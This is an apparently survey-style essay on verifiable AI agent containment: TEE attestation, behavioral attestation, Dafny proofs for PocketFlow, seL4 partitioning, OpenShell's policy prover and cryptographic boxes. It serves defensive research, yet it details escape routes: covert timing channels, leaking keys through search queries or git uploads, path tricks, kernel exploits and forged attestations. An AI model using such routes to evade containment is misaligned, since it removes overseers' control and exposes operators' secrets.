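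The attestation covers the Airlock VM's software, the identity of the agent's machine, the exclusive memory region, and the ban on sharing memory with the host. Other services could use this evidence to enforce containment. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest that a booking website could check that a request comes from an agent confined under a known policy. The owner of an encrypted model could release the decryption key only to a machine with the right attestation, so a copy of the encrypted weights would be useless elsewhere.

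The trusted base is still large. It includes the chip, the firmware, and the Airlock VM's operating system, policy engines and device software. Some of this software processes data that a hostile agent has written, so a bug there could let the agent out. Abdollahi and colleagues acknowledge that some covert channels remain. When the agent's machine accesses certain simulated device registers, the host handles the access, so a host that cooperates with the agent could read a message from the values or the timing. Airlock also does not prevent misuse of permitted services, so the agent could still leak a password by putting it in a search phrase.

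No commercial processor with the required Arm technology was available, so Abdollahi and colleagues used an emulator to check that Airlock worked and measured its speed on a small development board that imitates the technology in software. Across 12 kinds of task, with six runs each, Airlock raised the mean time from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds. Adding the outside ledger raised it to 95.0 seconds. These figures show the time added by separating the agent from its checks, because the comparison system already ran in one simulated confidential virtual machine. They give little indication of the speed on real hardware.

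### Attesting what an agent does

A measurement does not change when an authorized agent follows malicious instructions that it has read in a file. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem on supercomputers, where many users share storage and an agent usually has all the permissions of the user who started it. The paper proposes "behavioral attestation", repeatedly checking signed records of an agent's activity against a policy. Its system, AEGIS, is unrelated to the Aegis Protocol.

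The policy lists the files, network addresses and tools that the agent may use, and sets limits, such as how much data it may send. A program on each computer records the agent's requests to the operating system. Every second, the program signs a summary and sends it to a central verifier, which checks it against the policy. Depending on the violation, the supercomputer's job scheduler can slow, suspend or terminate the agent.

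The signature shows who sent the record, but no TEE attests to the program that wrote it. Li and colleagues assume that this program, the operating system's kernel and the scheduler are trustworthy. Their method is therefore closer to a compliance check on a log than to hardware attestation. Unlike a measurement, it can detect an action taken after the software has loaded, but only if the recorder is intact and the policy forbids the action.

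AEGIS detected all four types of attack that Li and colleagues staged, in three trials each, with a median delay of about half a second. Most of the delay comes from waiting for the next one-second report. The median amount of data sent before detection ranged from 50 to 519 bytes, depending on the attack. A 256-bit secret key is only 32 bytes, so an attacker could have sent one out before AEGIS reacted. Li and colleagues say their system does not prevent the initial attack step.

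AEGIS raised no false alarms in six harmless workflows with 42 actions. This is encouraging, but the sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of several per cent. In a controlled test, the policy rules and related checks caught three of the four attacks. AEGIS needed a list of known attack patterns to catch the other one, so an attacker who avoids those patterns might succeed.

### Trusting the manufacturer

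Hardware attestation replaces trust in the operator with trust in a manufacturer. Song points out that the verifier must trust the manufacturer's root keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to leaks through side channels such as timing. Someone who obtained a signing key could sign a false measurement, and the verifier would see valid certificates and the expected measurement.

*Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) proposes supporting chips from both Intel and AMD, so that a compromise at one company would not invalidate proofs from the other. This works well for a scientific calculation, which researchers can repeat on a second chip to compare the results. It is less useful for containment, because running a second copy of an agent on another chip would not show that the first had stayed in its sandbox, and would create another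 agent to contain.

Firmware flaws can also make attestations unreliable. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed a flaw that let a malicious cloud host read and change protected memory and forge attestations without physical access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD acknowledged the flaw and issued firmware updates. In November, The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported two more attacks on AMD's technology, one of which could also forge attestations. Verifiers need to keep up with such discoveries, because a new flaw may mean that a signature they previously trusted is no longer good evidence.

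### Physical attacks and the manufacturers' replies

An operator who owns the machine can also tamper with the hardware. In 2025, researchers published three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that use a small device attached to a server's memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) link the problem to the shift from TEEs on personal computers to confidential virtual machines on servers, which significantly changed the underlying technology.

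WireTap and Battering RAM affected servers with an older type of memory, but TEE.fail also works on newer ones. The researchers say on their website, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), that they extracted secret attestation keys from some fully updated machines that still had trusted status. SecurityWeek reports that the attack also breaks attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors, which depends on the affected confidential virtual machines. An operator with such a key could run an agent with no sandbox and sign a statement that the sandbox was loaded.

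In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel replied that the research did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations for the same reason, and referred to its existing technical paper. Both companies responded similarly in 2026 to DDRop, an attack that makes the processor read outdated memory. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the attack uses a device that costs less than $200, can forge attestations on Intel's technology, and cannot be fixed with a simple software patch.

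The replies are consistent with what AMD, at least, had already told its customers. Schneier objects that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to protect against. His objection is strongest when a verifier does not trust the machine's owner, who has physical access and controls the software. States verifying each other's data centres would be in this position, as would a regulator that suspects an AI company of running agents outside their declared sandbox.

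Physical attacks matter less if only the agent is hostile, because an agent cannot attach a device to its server without help from a person or a robot. Physical attacks also matter less for Proof-of-Guardrail as Jin and colleagues tested it, because the developer rents the machine and has no physical access to it. Amazon does have access, but users already have to trust Amazon to measure the software and protect the signing keys. Amazon therefore both runs and secures the chip, combining two roles that Schneier distinguishes.

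### Compared with zero-knowledge proofs

TEEs are much faster than zero-knowledge proofs for large computations. Proof-of-Guardrail adds a delay of 25% to 38%, while FlashProve's proofs take about 72 times as long as ordinary inference. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) cites TEE systems that took 1.05 to 2.13 times as long as unprotected inference on two image-recognition models. For language models, *NanoZK* (2026) reports sub-second delays for TEEs and minutes for its own proofs.

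TEEs compare less favourably if the operator has to replace its hardware. Song notes that attested inference works only on particular graphics processors, not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Zero-knowledge proofs are already fast enough for simple rules, so a TEE also offers less benefit there.

According to *ZK-SR117* (2026), a paper on bank audits, TEEs are faster and easier to deploy than zero-knowledge proofs, but zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust a hardware manufacturer.

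For containment, however, the verifier also needs to know what software controlled the agent's machine while the agent was running. A zero-knowledge proof about a committed log would verify equally well if the operator had computed it a week later on another computer. Attestation can at least provide evidence of what software a real machine loaded, including the rules for its network connections. But the verifier has to place some trust in the hardware, and still needs separate reasons to believe that the software enforces its rules.

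## PocketFlow: a machine-checked proof about an agent framework

Attestation shows which sandbox a machine loaded, but not whether the sandbox works. Formal verification can partly fill that gap. Moon and Varshney apply it to agent frameworks, the software that turns a language model's replies into actions. Their proof assumes nothing about the model. They compare it to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop by gravity when active control fails.

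The test case is PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines of code. A PocketFlow program, called a flow, is a graph of nodes that each do one job, such as reading a file. When a node finishes, it returns a label, and the framework follows the edge with that label to the next node. Larger frameworks such as LangChain have a similar loop at their core.

### A model that may do anything

The proof is in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer states conditions the code must satisfy, and the verifier accepts the code only if it can prove they always hold.

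The language model appears in the Dafny program as a method with no body. The method's declaration specifies only that it returns a value of the type `Action`, so the proof has to work for every value of that type at every step. Moon and Varshney call this stand-in a *havoc oracle*. The proof covers a helpful model, a model that an attacker has tricked and a model that is planning an escape. Random choices make no difference, because the proof covers every sequence of actions the model might produce.

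Real models return text, which a parser has to turn into an `Action`. The guarantee holds even if the parser misreads a harmless reply as a request to delete a file, because the proof covers that request too. But the parser must do nothing except return an `Action`, since running part of the text as code would break the guarantee.

The method works for *boundary-enforceable* properties, which the framework can decide from the action, its arguments, the resulting event and the program's state, without interpreting what any text means. "Read only files under `/workspace`" is one example. "Never mislead the user" doesn't qualify, because checking it requires interpreting text.

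### The example agent under the proof

The policy for PocketFlow has the same three rules as the example agent's. Suppose the model returns these four actions in turn, and refused requests don't count as steps:

| Action from the model | What the framework does | Steps used |
|---|---|---|
| read `/workspace/notes.txt` | reads the file | 1 |
| read `/home/keys.txt` | nothing | 1 |
| call `delete_files` | nothing | 1 |
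| call `search_docs` | calls the tool | 2 |

A refusal also counts as an event, but it has no effect. The theorem therefore restricts what the framework does, not just what it records.

The proof uses induction to cover all possible runs. The safety condition is that every path read so far begins with the workspace folder, every tool called so far is on the list, and the step count is at most 20. The condition holds at the start because nothing has happened yet. Suppose it holds before some step. If the model requests a permitted read, the framework adds one permitted path. If it requests a forbidden path or an unlisted tool, nothing changes. If the count is already 20, the framework blocks every request. The condition therefore still holds after the step, and so after any number of steps, regardless of why the model chose each action.

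### From a simple model to the framework

The induction is easy because the example leaves out most of what a framework does. Moon and Varshney therefore prove safety for a simple model and then show that it also holds for a detailed one.

Both are *transition systems*, which have a set of states, a starting state, the actions that the language model may return, and a set of events. A step takes a state s and an action a to an event e and a new state s′. Every pair of state and action must have at least one possible step, so every request has a defined response. A safety predicate Π(s, a, e, s′) is true for acceptable steps and false for all others. For the example agent, it is false for any step whose event is a read of `/home/keys.txt`.

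The abstract model M contains little more than the paths, tools and step count. The operational model I follows the framework's actual loop. A *refinement relation* pairs the states of M with those of I, and a second relation pairs their events. The proof has to establish three facts:

1. The two starting states form a pair.
2. Whenever the current states form a pair and I can take a step, M can take a step with the same action and a paired event, and the new states again form a pair.
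3. If the step in M is safe, the paired step in I is safe.

By the soundness theorem, if these facts hold and every step of M is safe whatever actions the language model returns, then every step of I is safe too. The starting states form a pair, and each step of I has a matching step in M, so by induction every run of I has a run of M that matches it step for step and uses the same actions. Every step of that run of M is safe because M is safe for all actions, and by the third fact the matching steps of I are also safe.

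Dafny would catch most programming errors when checking the second fact. For example, if the framework repeated a failed search without raising the step count, Dafny would reject the proof. Every tool call in M raises the count, so the repeated search would have no matching step in M.

### Four runs and an empty condition

Writing such proofs by hand takes a lot of expert time, so Moon and Varshney built a pipeline in which the language models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 write the formal models and the proofs. An AI that has seen the code might write a specification that merely describes what the code does, which the code would meet even if it were unsafe. The pipeline therefore has an "information barrier" that hides the code from the step that writes the safety property.

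Each specification also has to pass three checks before the final verification. Dafny must be able to parse it. Dafny must reject a version of the proof with almost all its content removed, since accepting it would mean the specification is too weak. Dafny must also reject a version of the proof where a language model has inserted a plausible error.

Moon and Varshney tested two flows, each with and without the barrier, for four runs in total. One flow reads files through an interface with four kinds of action, and the other looks up documents before it answers. Every path through both flows passed the checks, and Dafny verified each path in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens. Dafny's compiler then turned the verified program into a Python program, which recorded only permitted events in tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions.

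One of the successful specifications contained a safety condition that had no effect. The second flow keeps a list of documents it has read and should read only permitted ones. The pipeline's template had a field for tool calls but none for documents. With the barrier in place, the language model treated each document as a tool call, so the rule about permitted tools became a rule about permitted documents. Without the barrier, the model left the list of tool calls empty because the flow made no tool calls of the template's kind. The condition "every tool call on the list is permitted" is true of any empty list, and nothing in the specification restricted which documents the agent could read.

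This version passed all three checks because they test other parts of the proof. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each safety condition applies to a list that can contain something. That would catch this error, but a condition can pass that check and still be wrong. The case is a warning about letting AI systems write specifications, because Dafny can catch a mistake in a proof, whoever wrote it, but can't check whether the specification states the property the operator wanted.

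### What a more capable model could change

Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable, unlike assurances based on a model's training or on reading its reasoning. This is true of the theorem, because the proof covers every sequence of actions and a more capable model can only choose from the same sequences. For example, the step count stops at 20 for any model.

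But the theorem is about the operational model, and it applies to a real machine only if certain assumptions hold there. A more capable agent is better at finding the places where they fail. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that lets an ordinary program take full control of a machine and went unnoticed for almost a decade, until April 2026. A strong agent might find such a flaw even though a weak one probably never would. They reply that engineers can find and repair these gaps however capable the agent is. This is reassuring about known gaps, but the repair comes too late if the agent finds the gap first.

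The most important assumption is effect exclusivity, which here means that every effect goes through the `Action` type and appears as an event in the operational model. Direct calls to Python and open network access would violate it. The operational model leaves out timing and other side channels.

Effect exclusivity is plausible only if the operator puts the framework in a sandbox, as Moon and Varshney recommend. Yet they call the assurance from sandboxing merely empirical and the assurance from their own method universal. An agent that escapes the sandbox can act without the interface, so the combined system can be no more reliable than the sandbox against that kind of escape.

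The interface also has to be narrow. Suppose the operator gives the example agent a third tool, `run_shell`, which executes any command. The framework would check that `run_shell` is on the list, then let the agent use it to copy every file on the machine to an outside server. The theorem would still hold, because the agent called only listed tools. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that a general shell reduces the guarantee to whatever the shell allows. This is a serious restriction because many coding agents do most of their work through a shell.

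At the other extreme, a very narrow interface can limit even leaks through permitted tools. If `search_docs` accepted only phrases from a fixed list of 1,024, each search could carry at most 10 bits, ignoring timing. Twenty searches could carry about 200 bits, too few for a 256-bit key. But the agent would be much less useful, and it could send the rest of the key in a second run.

Finally, the policy has to be right. The PocketFlow theorem requires only that each path start with the text of the workspace folder's path and that each tool's name be on the list. The path `/workspace/../secrets.txt` passes, as it would in a careless compliance circuit. If the operator writes the folder as `/workspace` without a final slash, `/workspace-old/keys.txt` also passes. The theorem doesn't restrict a tool's arguments, so the agent can put a password in a search query. A stricter policy could fix the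 paths and limit the arguments, but someone has to think of these cases before Dafny can prove anything about them.

An operator could write an ordinary check in a few lines of Python. The proof adds the assurance that no route through the framework's loop skips the check. A careful programmer could probably confirm this by reading the framework's 100 lines. The benefit should be greater in a framework with dozens of kinds of action and complicated branches, but Moon and Varshney leave such frameworks to future work.

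### Proof-carrying code

So far only the operator has reason to believe the theorem. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, developed a way to convince someone else. They wanted an operating system to accept small programs from users it did not trust and run them inside its kernel, where a faulty program can damage everything. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, published the following year, describes the method in more detail:

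1. The code consumer, such as the operating system, publishes a safety policy.
2. The producer compiles a program and attaches a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The consumer works out from the code itself what the proof has to establish, and checks that the attached proof does so.
4. If the check succeeds, the consumer runs the program as often as it likes, without further safety checks.

Suppose the policy allows a program to read only entries 0 to 19 of a table. Before reading entry i, the program checks that 0 ≤ i < 20. The consumer derives the statement "if 0 ≤ i < 20, then i is between 0 and 19", which is easy to prove for whole numbers. If someone removes the check, the statement becomes "i is between 0 and 19" for every i, which is false and so has no proof. If someone changes the 20 to 10, the old proof may no longer fit, but if it does, the changed program is also safe. The consumer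 can therefore detect any tampering that makes the program unsafe, without needing a signature or trusting the producer.

The consumer must trust its proof checker and its policy. *Models for Security Policies in Proof-Carrying Code* adds that the policy must be consistent and that the host must correctly implement its side of it. In standard logic, a contradiction proves anything, so an inconsistent policy could let any program through.

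In 1997, the hard part was producing the proofs. Necula doubted that general program verification would scale to programs of realistic size, and hoped that compilers would generate proofs as they translated code. Language models may now offer another way to produce them. Because the consumer checks the proof, the AI that writes it can be unreliable or even hostile, but only if the consumer writes the policy. In the PocketFlow pipeline, language models also wrote the safety property, and the empty condition arose there.

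### Proving a theorem without revealing the program

Proof-carrying code requires the producer to hand over the program. An AI company might be unwilling to, because its framework contains trade secrets or because attackers could study it. The company could instead show in zero knowledge that a formal proof of the theorem exists.

zkPi does this for theorems in Lean. Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh of Stanford University presented it in 2024, and their paper later won the US National Security Agency's award for the best scientific cybersecurity paper, according to SoS-VO's *2025 Best Scientific Cybersecurity Paper Competition Winner*. zkPi's circuit checks the hidden Lean proof step by step. If the program is also secret, the theorem cannot include it openly and has to be something like "the program behind this commitment obeys the policy".

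Unlike Lean, Dafny turns each condition into formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that automatically searches for values that make a formula true. For the example agent, one formula might be true only if the step count was below 20 and adding one step took it above 20. No whole number satisfies both, so this violation is impossible. Parker, Piskac and colleagues developed a way to prove in zero knowledge that such formulas have no solution, hiding both the formulas and the proofs. Their approach seems a more natural fit for a framework verified in Dafny.

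Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking*, go further and prove that a secret, committed system meets a public specification. The prover publishes a certificate that gives each state a number. For the claim that the example agent eventually stops, the number could be 20 minus the steps taken. It falls with every step and cannot go below zero, so the agent must stop. Anyone can work out from the certificate which transitions would contradict it, such as a step that leaves the number unchanged. The prover then shows in zero knowledge that the secret system contains no such transitions.

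Their prototype handled systems with up to about 4,000 states within two hours, or about 2 million if simple linear rules describe the system. On a model of the handshake that opens an internet connection, the version for linear rules took about a minute to produce a proof and 10 seconds to check it. The example agent's step counter has only 21 states and follows a linear rule, so it would fit easily. File paths are strings, and a full framework would be much harder to describe this way. Berrang and colleagues also warn that the public certificate can reveal information about the secret system.

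### Which program is running

The consumer of proof-carrying code runs the same program it checked. An outsider who deals with an agent on a company's servers can't be sure that the program running there is the one the proof covers. The company could prove that one version of its framework obeys the policy and then run another version that lacks the path check. A commitment fixes which program the proof is about, but the company can still run a different one.

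The outsider therefore needs other evidence about the server, such as an attestation, and the attestation has to refer to the same program as the proof. Checking this takes more than comparing two hashes, because the PocketFlow proof is about Dafny source code, while the server runs Python that Dafny's compiler produced from it, and an attestation would measure a whole image that also contains the Python runtime and an operating system. If the source is public, the outsider can compile it, build the image and compare the measurement. If the source is secret, someone has to show that the measured image came from the committed source. Berrang and colleagues commit to a list of states or rules, which no machine can load directly, so their proof would also need evidence linking the measured image to the commitment.

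## seL4 and OpenShell: proofs about the operating system and the policy

An attested image usually contains an ordinary operating system, and PocketFlow's theorem doesn't cover an agent that escapes through a bug in that system. The most sensitive part is the kernel, which runs with full control of the hardware, so a fault there can undo every restriction above it. The seL4 kernel has a machine-checked proof that rules out most such faults.

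### What the 2009 proof established

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel reduced to basic services such as dividing up memory and passing messages between programs. Drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. This keeps the kernel to about 8,700 lines of C, few enough to verify.

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) proves that the kernel's C code matches a specification of what each request to the kernel should do. Like PocketFlow's, the proof is a refinement, which shows that each level of description does only what the level above allows. The top level is the abstract specification, the next adds the data structures, and the last is the C code.

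Most of the work on the proof went into more than 150 invariants, conditions that have to hold whatever the kernel does. One group concerns reused memory. If an agent could hand back a block of memory and keep a reference to it, it could later read whatever another program stored there. The proof shows that the agent can't keep such a reference.

If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or enters an infinite loop, and no program can subvert it with a malformed request. These guarantees apply to every program that runs on the kernel, however skilled the agent.

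The proof runs to about 200,000 lines and took around 20 person-years, 11 of them specific to seL4. Early use of the kernel had uncovered 16 defects in the C code, and verification uncovered another 144. Most were typos or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or created a security vulnerability.

Klein and colleagues concede that such a proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification, but argue that the specification is a third of the code's length and easier to reason about. Researchers later addressed this limitation better by using proofs to check the specification itself.

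### Integrity and information flow

seL4 controls access through *capabilities*, which are permissions that the kernel stores and programs cannot forge. A program without a capability for a piece of memory cannot touch it. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe proofs that the kernel enforces these permissions and controls the flow of information. Another proof covers the compiled kernel, which takes the compiler out of the trusted base.

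The seL4 project names three security properties. *Integrity* means that no program can write without authority, *confidentiality* means that no program can read without authority, and *intransitive noninterference* means that components are isolated from each other.

Noninterference is defined by comparing pairs of runs. Suppose the agent's part of the system holds a secret bit, and an accomplice elsewhere on the machine has no permitted connection to that part. The system runs once with the bit set to 0 and once with it set to 1. If the accomplice observes exactly the same thing both times, the bit has not leaked. Zhao objected to logs because one run cannot show this, whereas a proof of noninterference covers all pairs of runs.

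"Intransitive" means that permissions do not chain. A policy can let the agent send data to a gateway, and let the gateway send data to the network, without letting the agent reach the network directly.

### What the proofs assume

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the trusted base in unusual detail. The table gives the main assumptions, with an example of how each could fail.

| Assumption | Possible failure |
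|---|---|
| The hand-written assembly code is correct. | An error on entry to the kernel corrupts its data. |
| About 1,200 lines of boot code start the kernel correctly. | The kernel starts in a state that the proof does not cover. |
| The hardware works as the model predicts. | A memory fault changes a stored permission. |
| No device writes to memory where it should not. | A network card overwrites part of the kernel. |
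| The model includes every channel through which information can flow. | A program learns a secret from the timing of its own memory accesses. |

The last assumption applies only to the confidentiality proof, and the seL4 project says of it, "We know this not to be the case." That proof covers channels that use the kernel's stored data, such as the full table in the Multics example, but not timing channels.

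Software alone cannot fully close the timing channels. Researchers who examined x86 and Arm processors found no way to clear some of the internal state that one program leaves behind for the next, so some channels stayed open whatever the kernel did. Work reported in 2026 is adding timing requirements to seL4's proofs, but the processor has to meet them too.

One step also rests on human judgement. The kernel manages the hardware that translates memory addresses, and its own memory accesses go through that hardware. The developers listed the conditions under which this is safe and proved that the kernel meets them, but they did not machine-check that the list was complete.

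### An agent in a seL4 partition

seL4 can also act as a hypervisor, software that runs whole virtual machines. According to the seL4 project, a virtual machine can contain a full operating system such as Linux, and the kernel controls which others it can communicate with.

An operator could use this to divide the example agent's machine into three partitions:

1. The agent runs on Linux in the first. It has its own memory, a copy of `/workspace`, and one channel to the second partition.
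2. A gateway in the second partition checks each request and holds the key to the reporting service.
3. The network driver runs in the third and accepts data only from the gateway.

Suppose the agent uses Copy Fail, the Linux flaw mentioned earlier, to take full control of its virtual machine. If Linux enforced the agent's file rules and 20-step limit, the agent can now ignore them. It still has no capability for the gateway's memory or the network driver, so seL4 blocks any attempt to use them. Airlock is designed to provide a similar separation, but its firmware has no comparable proof.

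This strongly supports effect exclusivity, since the gateway becomes the only intended way out. But seL4's proofs do not cover the gateway. If the gateway's code for reading search phrases has a bug, the agent might use it to take over the gateway and send whatever the gateway can send.

Most network cards write directly to memory, and seL4's proof holds only if the drivers for such devices are also verified. The operator also has to choose a suitable machine, because the seL4 project warns that not every property is available on every platform and configuration. The 2009 proof covered a single processor core, whereas servers have dozens.

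### Why ordinary sandboxes have no such proof

Most agents run in containers or virtual machines. A container, such as Docker's, shares the host's Linux kernel, and the kernel hides other programs' files and processes from the container. A virtual machine, such as one run by Firecracker, has its own kernel and relies on a hypervisor for isolation. Moon and Varshney describe both as "operationally audited rather than formally verified", meaning that people inspect the code, test it and fix the flaws they find.

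One reason is that Linux has millions of lines of code. Klein and colleagues estimated that verifying a second kernel like seL4 would take about 6 person-years with the tools they had already built. At that rate, a million lines would take about 690 person-years. The true figure would probably be higher, because each new feature has to preserve the invariants of all the others.

Linux also changes constantly. When the seL4 team added a feature that changed less than 5% of the code, repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original effort, because the feature broke assumptions throughout the kernel. Small local changes took much less work.

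Language models may reduce the work these proofs require, as they did for PocketFlow's 100 lines. Until they do so for a large kernel, operators who want proven isolation have to run a small verified kernel underneath the large one, and give up some convenience and choice of hardware.

### OpenShell and its policy prover

A kernel with no bugs would still enforce a bad policy exactly as written. When an agent has many tools, it can be hard to see what a policy allows. For example, an operator may want an agent to read from GitHub, a site that hosts source code, but not to change anything there. The operator blocks every type of web request that writes data, but lets the program `git` connect to the site so that the agent can download code. `git` uses its own protocol inside the encrypted connection, where the rules about web requests do not apply, and the agent's access key permits writing.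 The agent can therefore upload changes even though every component works as designed.

NVIDIA has built a tool to find such combinations as part of OpenShell, open-source software for running agents in sandboxes. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon, not left to the agent* (2026) reports that OpenShell is part of a safety platform that NVIDIA introduced in September 2026, partly in response to agents escaping from test environments.

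NVIDIA's *OpenShell* page distinguishes the parts that enforce a policy from the part that analyses it. A sandbox restricts the agent's files and network access. A supervisor outside the agent's workload checks each outgoing request and adds the real access keys only after approving it. The *policy prover* analyses the permissions and either shows that they stay within a boundary the operator has set or gives a concrete action that exceeds it.

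The prover uses Z3, an SMT solver like the one Dafny uses. *Policy Prover*, a guide to the tool, explains that the prover turns the policy into constraints and checks whether any combination of concrete values satisfies a dangerous property. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, connects this with earlier work at Amazon Web Services, which applied such methods to its customers' access policies.

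### A query about a secret file

Suppose the operator of the example agent leaves a secret file at `/workspace/keys.txt` and writes four rules:

1. The agent may read any file under `/workspace/`.
2. The search program may send data to the search index.
3. The report program may send data to the reporting service.
4. `git` may exchange data with `code.example`, a site that hosts source code.

The operator asks whether the agent may both read the secret file and write to an outside host, meaning any host except the index and the reporting service. Let p be a path, b a program and h a host. The rules become two formulas:

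read(p): p begins with `/workspace/`  
send(b, h): (b = search and h = index) or (b = report and h = reports) or (b = git and h = `code.example`)

The query asks for values of p, b and h that make all of these true:

p = `/workspace/keys.txt`  
read(p)  
send(b, h)  
h ≠ index and h ≠ reports

The first line fixes p, which makes the second line true. For the third, the solver can try each part of send(b, h) in turn. The search program requires h = index and the report program requires h = reports, both of which contradict the last line. The values b = git and h = `code.example` satisfy every line, so the solver returns them. They show the operator a specific route to examine, in which the agent reads the keys and uploads them with `git`.

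If the operator deletes the fourth rule, only the two contradictory cases remain. The solver then finds no solution to the query, which proves that these rules permit no such route for any program or host, whereas tests could check only some programs and hosts.

Listing every case would not work for a large policy, because forty independent yes-or-no choices give more than a trillion combinations. A solver avoids checking most of them by working out why a choice failed and ruling out every other combination that would fail for the same reason.

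The solver's answer depends on how the operator words the query. The search index belongs to another company, so the agent could send it the keys in a search phrase. If the operator counts the index as an outside host, the solver again finds a way for the keys to leak, even without the fourth rule. The operator must then choose whether to move the keys out of `/workspace`, give up the search tool, or accept the risk. The solver does not detect that the original query left the index off the list of outside hosts.

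### When the agent asks for more access

Permissions also change during long tasks. An agent that meets a blocked action may propose a new rule, and people can't carefully review hundreds of such proposals. Watson presents the prover as a way to reason about these changes. For an action a, the query is:

new policy allows a, and boundary forbids a

If no action satisfies both conditions, the proposed policy is within the boundary, however complicated it is. But if the boundary allows only downloads from `code.example` and the proposed policy also allows uploads, the solver returns an upload as a counterexample.

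In one NVIDIA demonstration, an agent asked for read access to a public site it had no access key for. The prover found no new risk of the kinds it checks for, and OpenShell approved the request in about a second. Automatic approval saves reviewers a lot of time, but a read request can carry a secret in its URL, so an operator worried about leaks would need a stricter query.

Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* describes a larger experiment. In twelve sessions totaling nine hours, agents tried to obtain write access to a protected GitHub repository while an AI reviewer judged their proposals. The reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one malformed proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository. The result supports having a second check behind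 an AI reviewer, but it is weaker evidence for the prover, because an ordinary format check might also have stopped the malformed proposal.

In August 2026, Google released a similar tool, also based on Z3, for policies written in its Common Expression Language. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) gives a different reason for the tool: AI agents now write policies, and an agent may write one that passes existing tests but fails in production. A solver can catch this if someone other than the agent has stated what the policy should achieve.

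The solver's answers cover only the parts of the policy that it models. An experimental extension of NVIDIA's prover could not yet handle several features, including rules that deny access, ranges of network addresses and restrictions on individual tools. It reported these as unsupported, which is safer than returning an unreliable answer, but a person then has to review them.

### A correct policy and correct enforcement

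In the GitHub example, the software enforced a policy that permitted the harm. Copy Fail could let an agent defeat a policy that forbade the harm, because Linux did not enforce it. Catching both problems would have taken two proofs, one about the policy for the GitHub problem and one about the kernel for a flaw like Copy Fail.

OpenShell's prover provides the proof about the policy. NVIDIA says that the agent's output cannot influence enforcement, because enforcement takes place outside the agent's process. This is a good design, but the claim is true only while the sandbox is intact. If the model writes a program that exploits a kernel flaw, its output can influence enforcement. As a partial remedy, NVIDIA offers Sentry, an optional monitor that runs on a separate processor and can quarantine an agent that tries to cross its boundary, but there is no proof that Sentry will notice every attempt.

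seL4 gives the proof about enforcement. The kernel provably respects whatever capabilities the operator hands out, including a capability that gives the agent direct access to the network card. The proof does not show that the operator chose them well.

An operator who joined the two proofs could argue that no permitted combination of actions leads to the harm, and that the kernel permits nothing else. That would come much closer to a containment guarantee than either proof alone. seL4 already has a starting point, since another of its proofs covers a start-up program that sets up capabilities to match a written description. A solver could check that description for forbidden routes before the machine starts.

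However, the kernel's permissions are coarse. seL4 can control whether the agent may send messages to the gateway, but it can't distinguish a search from an upload. The gateway has to enforce that distinction, so it needs its own proof, perhaps in the style of PocketFlow's. The complete argument would have to show three things: that the agent can reach only the gateway, that the gateway passes on only what the policy allows, and that the policy allows no route to the harm.

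Terms would also have to have the same meaning in all three proofs. The solver treats `code.example` as a fixed host, but at run time some program has to look up its network address. If an attacker can change the result of that lookup, and nothing checks the identity of the machine at the resulting address, the agent's data could go to a host that isn't named in the policy.

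## Christiano's cryptographic box: running an AI entirely under encryption

The designs so far run the agent unencrypted and guard the ways it could get out. Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010) instead proposes hiding the AI's whole computation from the machine that runs it. The owner wants a useful answer from a very capable AI that nobody has reason to trust. Even without a network connection, the AI might learn to control the heat and radio waves its computer gives off. Christiano's solution is *fully homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer run any program on encrypted data without decrypting it.

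### Computing on encrypted bits

One of the simplest schemes uses only whole numbers. The secret key is an odd number, say 1,001. To encrypt a bit, the owner picks a small number, odd for 1 and even for 0, and adds a random multiple of the key:

- 1 becomes 5 + 7·1,001 = 7,012
- 0 becomes 4 + 12·1,001 = 12,016

To decrypt, the owner divides by 1,001 and checks whether the remainder is odd. A computer without the key can still calculate with the encrypted values, or *ciphertexts*:

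- The sum is 19,028. Its remainder is 9, which is odd, so it decrypts to 1 + 0 = 1.
- The product is 84,256,192. Its remainder is 20, which is even, so it decrypts to 1·0 = 0.

These two operations are enough to run any program that takes a fixed number of steps. Real keys are much longer, and nobody knows an efficient way to find one from its near-multiples. In the public-key version, anyone can encrypt but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt.

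The small numbers 5 and 4 are called noise, and they grow with each multiplication. If the computer multiplies five copies of 7,012, the noise becomes 5⁵ = 3,125, which is more than the key. The remainder is then 122, so the result decrypts to 0 when it should be 1.

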